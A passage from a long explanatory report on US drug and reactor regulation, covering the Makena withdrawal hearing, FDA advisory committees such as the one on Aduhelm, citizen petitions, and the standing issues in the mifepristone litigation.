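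The hearing took place by video on October 17–19, 2022. It followed the FDA's Part 15 rules for public hearings, with an advisory committee added, and was less formal than the Part 12 hearing that Vanda expects. CDER argued for withdrawal and Covis argued against it. Each side could name three people to question the other's speakers, and the panel and Witten also asked questions.

The panel had 15 voting members and a nonvoting industry representative. Ten of the 16 were practicing obstetricians. The others included a biostatistician, an epidemiologist, and representatives of patients and consumers.

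Twenty members of the public spoke, and anyone could send written comments until November 3. The speakers included patients who said Makena had helped them and doctors worried about its long-term effects on children. Some accused other speakers of having undisclosed financial interests. Members of the public had no right to question either side, although Witten could choose to ask written questions on behalf of other participants.

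Because CDER had proposed the withdrawal, the FDA gave the decision to other officials. Celia Witten came from the center that regulates vaccines and other biological products. Janet Woodcock, who was acting Commissioner while Covis's request was pending, recused herself because she had dealt with Makena at CDER. The agency's chief scientist took her place. A new Commissioner, Robert Califf, and a new chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, made the final decision together.

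The FDA also separated the Commissioner's office from CDER on this matter. It ended the separation shortly before the decision was issued so that the two could plan how to carry out the decision, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*. As at the NRC, though, the advocates and the decision-makers worked for the same agency.

### The questions and the votes

On the last day the panel voted on three questions:

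1. Did PROLONG confirm that Makena benefits newborns? All 15 members voted no.
2. Does the available evidence show that Makena reduces preterm births in the women it is approved for? Thirteen voted no, one voted yes and one abstained.
3. Should the FDA let Makena stay on the market while someone designs and runs another confirmatory trial? Fourteen voted no and one voted yes.

Covis had already conceded the first point in a letter that July. That concession alone gave the FDA legal grounds for withdrawal, so the main dispute was over whether the agency should withdraw the drug.

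Covis complained that Witten had narrowed the third question at the hearing and so kept the panel from voting on a plan to restrict Makena to higher-risk women during a new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena Panel Vote Adversely Influenced By Framing Of Withdrawal Question, Covis Says*. A separate vote on that plan would have been fairer to Covis but probably would not have saved the drug. Several members discussed the higher-risk group, and even one who thought there might be a case for it said the company had not made that case.

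It is hard to know how much the hearing changed people's minds between the 9–7 vote in 2019 and the 14–1 vote in 2022, because the panel had different members and researchers had published more studies in the meantime. Obstetricians made up most of the second panel, so a shortage of them does not explain the change.

### Why the argument about higher-risk women failed

Covis mainly argued that the two trials had studied different women. In the Meis trial, 55 percent of the placebo group had delivered early, compared with only 22 percent in PROLONG. The women also differed in race, education, pregnancy history and drug or alcohol use. Covis argued that Makena might work for women at high risk, and that PROLONG might have enrolled too few of them to show it.

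CDER replied that both trials had used nearly the same entry criteria, and that a woman's risk of early delivery does not determine whether a drug will help her. If 40 percent of a high-risk group would deliver early without treatment, an ineffective drug leaves the figure at 40 percent. If Makena worked better at higher risk, the gap between the drug and the placebo should have widened as the number of risk factors rose. CDER found no such pattern in PROLONG, even among women with three or more of six risk factors. In the Meis trial, neither Black women nor women whose earlier baby had arrived before 34 weeks had responded better than others.

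Covis also presented an analysis of 87 higher-risk women in PROLONG, about 5 percent of the total, who seemed to benefit. After seeing the trial's results, it had chosen both this subgroup and a new way of measuring the length of pregnancy, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance, as with Vanda's secondary results. The new measure also counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth at the same point in pregnancy.

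The company itself called this analysis "hypothesis generating". Witten agreed, and concluded that it could justify another trial but not continued approval.

Covis also argued that PROLONG might have been too small to detect a real benefit, because fewer women than expected delivered early. In *Final Closing Summary*, Stein answered for CDER by citing the trial's confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data. For birth before 37 weeks, the relative risk was 1.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.28. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, so the lower bound of 0.88 represents a 12 percent reduction. The data were hard to reconcile with anything larger, including the 32 percent reduction reported in the Meis trial.

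The two sides also disagreed about how withdrawal would affect a new trial. Covis thought the trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. Most of the panel thought it would be easier if Makena were withdrawn. The patient representative said that she would find a way to get an approved drug rather than risk a placebo. One member worried that withdrawal would also scare women away from a trial.

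The decision was more sensitive because preterm birth is especially common among Black women in the United States. A speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that results from American women of color should count for more than results from white women in Europe. But PROLONG had included 113 Black women in the United States, and CDER found no sign of a benefit for Black women in the trial. Elise Erickson, a nurse-midwife and researcher, told the panel that people could not assume the drug worked for Black women without better data.

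Nobody proved that Makena was ineffective. Susan Ellenberg, a panel member, said the evidence had returned to "square zero", where it stood before anyone had studied the drug. The outcome therefore depended on which side the uncertainty should count against. Under the drug statute it counts against the company, because a drug needs substantial evidence of effectiveness to be on the market. Makena also carried known risks, such as blood clots.

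### Forty-nine months

Witten recommended withdrawal in January 2023, and both sides filed responses in March. On April 6, Califf and Bumpus withdrew Makena and its eight generic versions with immediate effect. They refused the company's request for a delay, BioPharma Dive reported. The dates in the FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) and Amag's announcement of the trial results show where the time went:

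| Stage | Dates | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---:|
| Trial failure announced to withdrawal proposed | March 8, 2019 – October 5, 2020 | 19 |
| Proposal to grant of a hearing | October 5, 2020 – August 18, 2021 | 10 |
| Grant to first day of hearing | August 18, 2021 – October 17, 2022 | 14 |
| First day of hearing to withdrawal | October 17, 2022 – April 6, 2023 | 6 |
| Total | | 49 |

Makena stayed on the market throughout, but doctors prescribed it less without waiting for the FDA. The company reported that use had fallen by 45 percent after PROLONG's publication.

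The hearing lasted only three days, so eliminating it would have saved almost no time. The FDA could have saved much more by deciding on the hearing request sooner and preparing faster. Even without a hearing, Makena would have stayed on the market for the 19 months before CDER proposed withdrawing it, unless CDER took that long partly because it expected opposition.

### The Avastin precedent

The FDA had held a similar hearing in 2011 on Avastin, a cancer drug made by Genentech. The agency had given Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because the drug delayed tumor growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer.

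In December 2010, CDER proposed withdrawing approval of Genentech's Avastin for breast cancer. After a two-day hearing in June 2011, a panel voted unanimously against Genentech, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval that November. The process took 11 months from proposal to decision, compared with 30 for Makena, so the existing rules allowed the FDA to move much faster than it did with Makena.

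The stakes for the company were different because Makena had only one approved use, whereas Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. According to Fortune (2023), Makena was the first drug with this kind of early approval that the FDA had formally forced off the market. Other companies had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily once the agency made its intentions clear.

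In STAT's *What the Makena vote means about accelerated approval, trust, and the FDA* (2022), a member of the Avastin panel described the Makena vote as a repeat of the Avastin dispute.

### Congress replaces the hearing

Congress changed the procedure on December 29, 2022, ten weeks after the Makena hearing. The new law did not apply to Makena because CDER had already published its proposal. For later cases, it replaced the hearing with a shorter set of steps. Before withdrawing an accelerated approval, the FDA must:

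- explain the proposed withdrawal to the company and invite public comments, then publish a response to them;
- offer the company a meeting with the Commissioner or a designated official;
- let the company appeal in writing to the Commissioner or an official who did not take part in proposing the withdrawal;
- consult an advisory committee if the company asks, unless one has already advised on the issues.

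To address slow trials, the law also lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug gets accelerated approval, and it requires companies to report on their progress every six months. For a drug like Makena, starting the trial early could matter more than the shorter appeal, because patients are easier to recruit before they can get the drug outside the trial.

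The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma made by the Swedish company Oncopeptides. The agency had granted it accelerated approval in February 2021. That July, the FDA warned that patients in the confirmatory trial had died sooner on Pepaxto than on the comparison drug. Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in October but later decided to defend the approval. In September 2022, an advisory committee voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks.

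CDER formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023, and Oncopeptides appealed in August. The FDA gave the appeal to Peter Marks, the head of its biologics center, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal*. Marks withdrew the approval on February 23, 2024.

This took about seven months from proposal to decision, less than a quarter of the time Makena took. But the decision came 31 months after the FDA's warning, because CDER again took a long time to make its formal proposal. The delay put fewer patients at risk because the company had already stopped selling the drug.

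Companies lose the chance to question CDER's scientists in public. Such questioning would probably have made little difference in the Makena case, since both sides had set out their analyses in writing before the hearing and mostly disagreed about how to interpret the same data.

### Tavneos

The short procedure covers only accelerated approvals. Before withdrawing a drug with ordinary approval, the FDA must offer an opportunity for a hearing, although it can refuse the hearing by summary judgment. The health secretary can suspend an approval before a hearing if the drug poses an imminent hazard.

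Amgen is now using the ordinary procedure to defend Tavneos, a treatment for a rare autoimmune disease that damages blood vessels. In January 2026, the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug voluntarily, and the company refused (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug*). The agency had linked the drug to 76 cases of liver injury, including eight deaths. On April 30, the FDA (2026) published a notice that proposed withdrawal and offered a hearing.

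CDER's most serious allegation is that, in the original application, ChemoCentryx, which Amgen now owns, made the drug look effective and did not tell the FDA about an earlier analysis that failed to support that conclusion. Live questioning could be more useful here than it was for Makena, because part of the dispute is about what people did with the data.

On July 23, Amgen submitted its evidence, including more than 70 studies of patients in ordinary care, Reuters reported. In its filing, Amgen (2026) argued that it was entitled to win outright, or at least to a hearing. Tavneos can stay on the market until the FDA makes a final decision.

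## Expert advisory committees

The panel that voted on Makena in 2022 was an advisory committee, a group of outside experts that discusses a question, usually in public, and gives an agency advice it need not follow. Unusually, this committee sat as part of a hearing. The FDA normally convenes one without a hearing, while its reviewers are still deciding whether to approve a drug.

At an ordinary committee meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers each present their view of the drug, and the experts question both. There are no parties, and nobody carries a burden of proof. Committee members can raise any concern, whereas an NRC licensing board decides only the contentions it has admitted. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that committee members may ask questions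 neither the company nor the FDA had thought of.

A committee can also advise against a drug the FDA wants to approve, even though section 505 provides no hearing in that case. But a committee has much less power than a hearing officer. It takes no sworn testimony, cannot order anyone to hand over documents, and makes no findings that bind the agency.

### How a meeting works

The FDA has 31 standing advisory committees and decides for itself whether to consult one about a drug, according to RAPS's *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. If a drug has a new active ingredient, a 2007 law requires the FDA either to consult a committee or to explain in its decision letter why it did not. A company can ask for a committee meeting, as Vanda did for its jet lag drug, but the agency can refuse.

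The FDA then chooses who will attend. Most voting members are doctors or scientists, and a few represent patients or consumers. The agency usually adds temporary members who know the disease in question. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covered 88 meetings and found that half the voting members were temporary. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' majority view 87.5 percent of the time and the permanent members' 80.7 percent. That difference could be due to chance, so it is not strong evidence that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it.

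Federal law generally bars committee members from advising on a matter in which they have a financial interest, such as shares in the company or a competitor. The FDA checks members' interests before each meeting. It can grant a waiver if its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes the waivers. Finding experts without conflicts is hardest for rare diseases, because the few specialists may all have worked on the company's trials.

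The company and the FDA's reviewers each write a briefing document, which the agency posts at least two business days before the meeting. These documents may be the first place outsiders can read what the reviewers think of the evidence. Meetings can also reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*).

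At the meeting, the company and the reviewers give presentations and answer questions. The committee also sets aside time, sometimes an hour or more, for an open public hearing, when patients, doctors and campaigners can make short statements. This is not an evidentiary hearing, and the speakers have no right to question the company or the FDA.

The FDA writes the question the committee votes on, and the wording can affect the answer. A member might think a cancer drug's benefits outweigh its risks but still prefer to wait for a larger trial. For selinexor, a multiple myeloma drug, the FDA asked whether to delay approval until results from such a trial were available. The committee voted 8–5 for delay, but the FDA approved the drug without waiting, according to Daval and colleagues and RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*.

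Members vote at the same time, then explain their votes one by one. These explanations can be more useful than the count, since a yes-or-no vote can hide considerable doubt. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined the cancer drugs committee's transcripts from 2008 to 2022 for members who said they struggled to choose. Robert Califf, who made the final Makena decision as FDA Commissioner, once suggested that committees might do better to deliberate without voting. Without a vote, the public would lose a simple way to tell whether the agency took the advice.

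### How often the FDA follows the advice

Researchers have repeatedly compared committee votes with what the FDA did next. The table combines results from Daval and colleagues, two earlier analyses they cite, the study of temporary members, and a study of 376 votes described in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees*.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| 1997–2006 | Decisions on new drugs | 72% |
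| 2008–2015 | 376 votes | 78% |
| 2010–2021 | 298 votes on drug approvals, safety and withdrawals | 88% |
| 2017–2021 | 88 meetings on approvals and safety | 85% |
| 2017–2022 | 133 approval decisions | 86% |

The studies covered different kinds of decisions and tracked the FDA's subsequent actions for different lengths of time, so the rise in the figures does not prove that the agency became more likely to follow its committees' advice.

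Waiting time matters a lot for new drugs. Daval and colleagues checked the FDA's decisions one year after each vote and again in November 2022:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The later column leaves out eight votes that the committees replaced with newer ones.)

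The last column shows that the FDA granted approval after a third of negative votes, but these approvals were not necessarily overrides. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The longer wait gave a company time to run another trial, which might have changed the committee's mind too. The FDA held only eight repeat votes on new drugs in the whole period, and in six of them a committee that had first voted no then voted yes.

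The 2008–2015 study, by contrast, made the FDA look stricter than its advisers, partly because it followed decisions for only a year. It found 62 cases in which the agency was stricter, most of them involving new products. The FDA later approved 29 of those products.

Agreement is also weak evidence of influence. The committee may have persuaded the FDA, or it may have reached the conclusion the agency was going to reach anyway. Members read the FDA reviewers' opinion before they vote, and the agency picks the panel and the question it votes on. To measure influence, a researcher would need to know what the FDA's intentions were before the meeting.

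The FDA's drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Among newly approved drugs, the share that had gone to a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory*. Some of that decline may reflect better targeting, since meetings about easy cases waste time. But an agency that chooses when to consult a committee can also avoid doing so when it expects unwelcome advice.

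### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known case of the FDA approving a drug against the advice of its advisory committee. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail. It then analyzed more of the data and reported that the drug had slowed patients' decline at the highest dose in one trial but not in the other.

In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory committee voted against accepting the favorable trial of Aduhelm as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other member was uncertain. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, on a different ground. Aduhelm cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that reasoning.

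Three members resigned. One was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, who told The New York Times that it was possibly the worst approval he could recall the agency making, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication. (He later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.)

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was abandoning the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. It also said it would end the trial that was supposed to confirm the drug's benefit, so nobody found out whether the committee was right about Aduhelm. The FDA's theory about plaque has more support than it did in 2021, because a later trial of Leqembi, another drug that clears amyloid, found a modest slowing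 of decline. In 2023 a committee voted unanimously that the trial had confirmed a benefit.

The Aduhelm committee could not stop the approval, and no member could appeal it. But seven months before the decision, its meeting put the weaknesses of the evidence on the public record, where doctors and insurers could read about them.

### Fewer meetings and published rejection letters

In 2025 the FDA's leaders turned against committee meetings on individual drugs. In September George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center (CDER), said the agency "would like to get away" from them. He argued that the meetings took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA" and that committees should spend their time on broader questions. One of his examples was how to measure whether a drug helps patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, since the answer would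 apply to many companies.

Tidmarsh soon disputed reports that the FDA was abandoning the meetings, and the FDA said it would decide case by case whether to hold them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. He resigned in November. KFF Health News reported that the FDA had held seven committee meetings since President Trump returned to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. The FDA held none between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

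His argument for broader questions has merit. Califf had made it too, saying in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future* that committees were best used for context. A meeting about how to measure jet lag, held before Vanda designed its trials, might have spared both sides years of dispute. But general advice cannot identify flaws in a particular trial, such as the unusually high rate of early births in the first Makena trial's placebo group.

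Tidmarsh also said the meetings were redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its complete response letters. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly, according to the FDA.

The letters do contain information that companies leave out of their public statements. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of them with what the companies had told the public. The companies' press releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Other companies facing similar problems could not learn from the reasons that went unreported.

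But a letter is a poor substitute for a meeting. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, pointed out that the agency uses a meeting to seek advice before it decides, and a letter to explain a decision it has already made. The letters also cover only refusals. The FDA publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, but the Aduhelm committee's objections would have been much less useful after the approval.

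The publication policy has also been unstable. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) objected that the FDA had long kept every part of an unapproved application confidential. RAPS's *Expert* reported that Eva Temkin, one of the firm's lawyers, later argued that publication violated the agency's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act. In April 2026 the FDA paused the releases after an unnamed drug manufacturer petitioned for advance notice, which would let companies contest planned disclosures. The agency confirmed the pause in July and resumed publishing days later. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases appeared to have stopped again by November 12.

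In 2025, the FDA also tried a different kind of panel, made up of scientists chosen by Commissioner Marty Makary. One panel discussed antidepressants in pregnancy and another discussed hormone treatment for menopause. Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, attended the hormone panel and said the public had no chance to review its materials or comment. She and other critics found these panels one-sided. In 2022, before he led the agency, Makary attacked the FDA for approving a Covid booster for young teenagers without consulting its vaccine committee.

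The FDA went against three of the seven committee votes in 2025, approving two drugs after negative votes and rejecting one after a positive vote, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies estimated that the FDA went against 16 percent of votes in 2020–2024. If that rate still applied and the decisions were independent, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9 percent of the time. The fall in meetings is much stronger evidence of a policy change than the disagreements are.

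### The meetings return

After Makary left in the spring of 2026, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas decided to restore the routine use of committees and to consult them on disputed decisions from Makary's time, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). In late July the gene therapy committee met to discuss two treatments that the FDA had rejected, one for Duchenne and one for melanoma.

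Shortly before those meetings the committee had only four standing members, and the FDA could name the rest as late as two days beforehand. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official who once ran the committee system, told BioSpace (*FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*) that filling every seat was different from finding the right people. Standing members also remember how they handled earlier cases, which a panel recruited for one meeting cannot do.

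Another July meeting showed how much the choice of members can matter. The FDA asked its compounding committee about several peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that some people take for supposed health benefits. The committee advises on ingredients that pharmacies may use to mix drugs. Seven members had ties to peptide businesses, by BioCentury's count, and FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting. The committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or helpful, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026).

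The revival may not last, because the law gives the FDA wide discretion over consulting committees on drug approvals, and each new leader can change the practice again. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has announced that Sara Brenner will become acting commissioner when Diamantas leaves, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### The reactor safeguards committee

The NRC has less freedom to ignore its expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, because of what happened at Lagoona Beach. In June 1956 an earlier version of the committee advised the AEC that it did not have enough information to be sure the planned reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted the construction permit that August and did not publish the advice. Members of Congress were angry when they found out.

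In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into the Atomic Energy Act, requiring it to review each application for a power reactor's construction permit or operating license and to make its report public, apart from classified material. The committee's advice still does not bind the agency, but the agency can no longer avoid a report by not asking for one, or hide a report it dislikes. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the Lagoona Beach reactor and caused a partial meltdown, which harmed nobody outside the plant.

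The committee's members serve fixed terms and issue written reports, so the NRC cannot assemble a new panel for each reactor as the FDA partly does for each drug. But the Commission appoints the members and can influence how much they examine.

On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule that would focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The agency wants to save time to meet the deadlines in Executive Order 14300. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change would direct the committee's expertise to "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it, according to Newsroom America.

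A committee of about fifteen experts can reasonably spend less time on the tenth copy of a familiar design than on the first. But reviewers may not know an issue is significant until they have examined it. The corroded steel at Oyster Creek was in the country's oldest operating commercial plant, and its technology was not novel. A narrow reading of the rule could steer the committee away from such problems before anyone realizes how serious they are.

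The change also weakens the NRC's case for turning the mandatory hearing into an early public meeting, because that case rested partly on the staff's consultations with this committee. If the committee now examines less, an uncontested application will get less outside scrutiny at both the committee and hearing stages.

The NRC is using a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to seriously oppose. Unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, the rule takes effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest. The rule cannot repeal the committee's duties under the Act, so the NRC has more freedom to narrow a review than to skip one the statute requires.

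## How the public can contest a drug approval

An advisory committee meeting is usually the public's only chance to address the FDA about a drug before approval, and the agency can decide not to hold one. A patient, doctor, rival company or state that expects the FDA to make a mistake cannot intervene and usually cannot read the evidence. Most other ways to object are useful only after the drug is on sale.

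### Why the file is closed

A drug application describes how the company makes the drug and what happened in its trials. Much of this is protected as either a trade secret or confidential commercial information. A trade secret is a commercially valuable formula, process or device used to make a product. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers valuable business information that a company customarily keeps private, which can include unpublished trial results. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold both, and federal officials can face criminal penalties for revealing them without authorization.

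Before approval, the FDA normally won't confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. Under section 314.430 of its rules, the agency also keeps the application's data confidential, although the Commissioner can release a summary when the public needs it to consider a specific issue, such as a question before an advisory committee. The FDA departed from this practice in 2025, when it began releasing complete response letters.

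Outsiders can get some information about a drug from public trial registries and company announcements, but neither source includes the drug's application. In a reactor case, by contrast, petitioners can read most of the application and have to identify the passages they dispute.

After approval, the FDA publishes the drug's label and its own scientists' reviews, with protected details removed. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency must post them within 30 days. The documents include a summary of any serious disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. The full trial reports and individual patients' data usually stay confidential, so outsiders who criticize the FDA's analysis often cannot repeat it.

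### Citizen petitions

Anyone can file a citizen petition, which is a formal request for the FDA to take some action, such as adding a warning to a drug or withdrawing its approval. The FDA must respond to a petition, whereas someone who speaks at a committee meeting gets a few minutes and no right to a reply. The petitioner must state the factual and legal grounds for the request and include any relevant information that hurts their case (Schmitt and Malecha, *Escaping Petition Purgatory*, 2025).

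The FDA has 180 days to grant the petition, deny it or send a tentative response. In a tentative response, the agency can simply say that it needs more time, which meets the deadline without deciding the petition. In 2002, anti-abortion groups petitioned against mifepristone, a drug the FDA had approved two years earlier for ending early pregnancies, and they waited 14 years for a substantive answer.

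That was an extreme case, but long waits are common. George Mason University (2016) reported that final decisions took an average of 2.85 years, almost six times the 180-day limit. Many other petitions had been pending for 10 to 13 years. If the average covers only petitions the FDA had decided, it understates the wait a new petitioner should expect.

Most petitions fail. The FDA granted 19 percent of those filed between 2001 and 2010 and denied the rest. The George Mason researchers found that most denials were for insufficient or unconvincing evidence. Petitioners with legal and scientific expertise succeeded more often, and the FDA preferred small changes to sweeping ones. A request for a new warning therefore probably has a better chance than a request to take the drug off the market.

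The overall success rate is a poor measure of how ordinary citizens fare, because drug companies file most petitions. Brand-name companies filed 68 percent of petitions from 2001 to 2010, and more than three-quarters of their petitions targeted generic drugs, so these challenges made up more than half of the total. Delaying a generic by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

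Congress responded with section 505(q) of the drug statute, which covers petitions that could delay a generic drug or a biosimilar (a close copy of a biological medicine). The FDA cannot delay approval because of such a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must also take final action on the petition within 150 days, according to an FDA report to Congress. A tentative response does not meet this deadline, so a company opposing a generic can get a final answer years before a patient who asks for a safety warning.

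The FDA usually denies these petitions in the end. According to RAPS (2016), the agency had granted fewer than one for every ten it had denied since 2008, and it complained that meeting the deadline took staff away from other work. The number of petitions later fell. In a report covering the years through 2021, the FDA suggested that its 2019 guidance on how it applies the law may have contributed.

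Under rules from the 1960s, the FDA published petitions for comment, and people adversely affected by its response could object and request a public hearing. Schmitt and Malecha report that in 1979 petitioners lost the ability to request a hearing. The FDA can still choose to hold one on a petition.

### Joining someone else's hearing

If a company gets a formal hearing on a refusal or withdrawal of approval, other people can ask to take part, as the FDA invited them to do in Vanda's case. Under the Part 12 rules, they usually join as "nonparty participants". They can attend, submit written testimony and documents, file briefs and present oral argument, but they cannot cross-examine witnesses or send the parties written questions. Someone whose petition is the subject of the hearing has the same rights as a party.

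This lets a patient group add evidence, but only if the FDA refuses or withdraws approval of a drug, the company contests that decision, and the agency grants a hearing. Nonparty participants also cannot appeal under section 505, which gives that right to the applicant, whereas an admitted intervenor in a reactor case can appeal the license.

### Suing over an approval

Everyone else has to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, usually in a trial court. FDA rules require them to petition the agency first. Once the FDA makes a final decision on the petition, they can go to court without asking it to reconsider. If the agency never decides, they can ask a judge to find that it has delayed unreasonably.

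The general time limit for suing is six years. The FDA answered the 2002 mifepristone petition in 2016, which gave the petitioners a new decision to challenge long after the original approval. They and their allies sued in November 2022, more than six years after that answer, and an appeals court thought the challenge to the original approval was probably too late. If the FDA had denied the petition in 2003, the time to sue would normally have run out in 2009. The time limit now protects the FDA less, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that it starts when a decision first injures the person suing. Someone injured recently may therefore be able to challenge an old decision.

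The plaintiffs were four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors. They challenged the approval and two later FDA decisions. In 2016 the FDA extended mifepristone's approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten and cut the required doctor visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for the remaining visit. In 2019 the associations had petitioned against the 2016 changes, and the FDA denied the petition in a 40-page response, according to Public Citizen's *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. FDA*.

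In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the approval of mifepristone. Schmitt and Malecha write that courts had generally not reviewed the science behind a drug approval before then. The Supreme Court put the order on hold during the appeals, so the drug stayed on sale. The Fifth Circuit then rejected the challenge to the original approval but found that the 2016 and 2021 changes were probably unlawful.

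The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) without deciding whether the FDA had acted lawfully. The Court held, in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, that the plaintiffs lacked the standing the Constitution requires for a federal lawsuit, because they neither prescribed nor used mifepristone and were objecting to what the FDA let other people do.

The doctors said they might have to treat women with complications, and perhaps complete an abortion against their consciences. Kavanaugh answered that federal law lets doctors refuse, and that the plaintiffs had not identified one doctor forced to take part since 2000. The doctors also said that treating these women would take time away from other patients and could raise their insurance costs. The Court found this too speculative. It also worried that the same reasoning would let teachers in border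 states challenge immigration policies that filled their classrooms.

The associations argued that they had standing because they had spent money on studies, public campaigns and petitions to the FDA. The Court replied that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". Although the FDA must answer a citizen petition, an organization therefore cannot sue merely because it spent money preparing one.

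The Court said the possibility that nobody else could sue was no reason to find that these plaintiffs had standing, because some questions belong to the political process. Roll Call's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to medication abortion drug* (2024) quotes Kavanaugh advising opponents to take their concerns to the FDA, the president, Congress and their fellow citizens.

Others may find it easier to show standing. A company that loses sales to a rival's newly approved drug has a financial injury, and Vanda went to court to fight a generic version of its drug Hetlioz. A patient who still depends on a drug with a hidden danger might also have standing. A patient who was harmed and has stopped taking the drug would have more trouble, because withdrawing it would not undo the injury. She could sue the manufacturer for compensation, but the lawsuit would not reopen the FDA's decision.

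### Mifepristone since the ruling

States have taken over much of the effort to restrict mifepristone. Louisiana argues that letting prescribers mail the pills undermines its abortion ban, and it wants a court to restore in-person dispensing nationwide. The FDA and the drug's makers opposed this in July 2026, arguing that it would disrupt the agency's current safety review, according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*.

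At a hearing in September, Fifth Circuit judges asked whether Louisiana could legally blame the FDA for pills that other people mail into the state (Mckendry, *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit*, 2026). The doctors' case had failed because of a similar problem. A state may have better evidence of injury, such as the cost of treating patients, but it still has to connect the injury to the FDA. The court had not ruled by early October, and the Supreme Court has blocked any change to access until the case comes before it again.

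At the FDA's request, a federal judge in Texas paused another suit, which seeks to revoke mifepristone's approval entirely. The judge will not hear it before December, according to *Federal judge pauses mifepristone case until after elections* (Moseley-Morris, 2026).

The FDA also faces challenges from people who think it restricts mifepristone too much. Doctors who prescribe the drug have a more direct route to standing than doctors who object to it, because the restrictions govern their own work. AFP's *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'* reported that a court in July found some of the restrictions unlawful and ordered the FDA to reconsider them.

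Opponents have made more progress through the political route that Kavanaugh recommended. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the safety review described in *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year* (Perrone, 2026). The FDA expects to finish the study by mid-December and report on it by March 2027, and will then decide whether to change the rules. It is also considering several petitions. If the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval, only the manufacturer could request a hearing.

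### Why vape shops could sue

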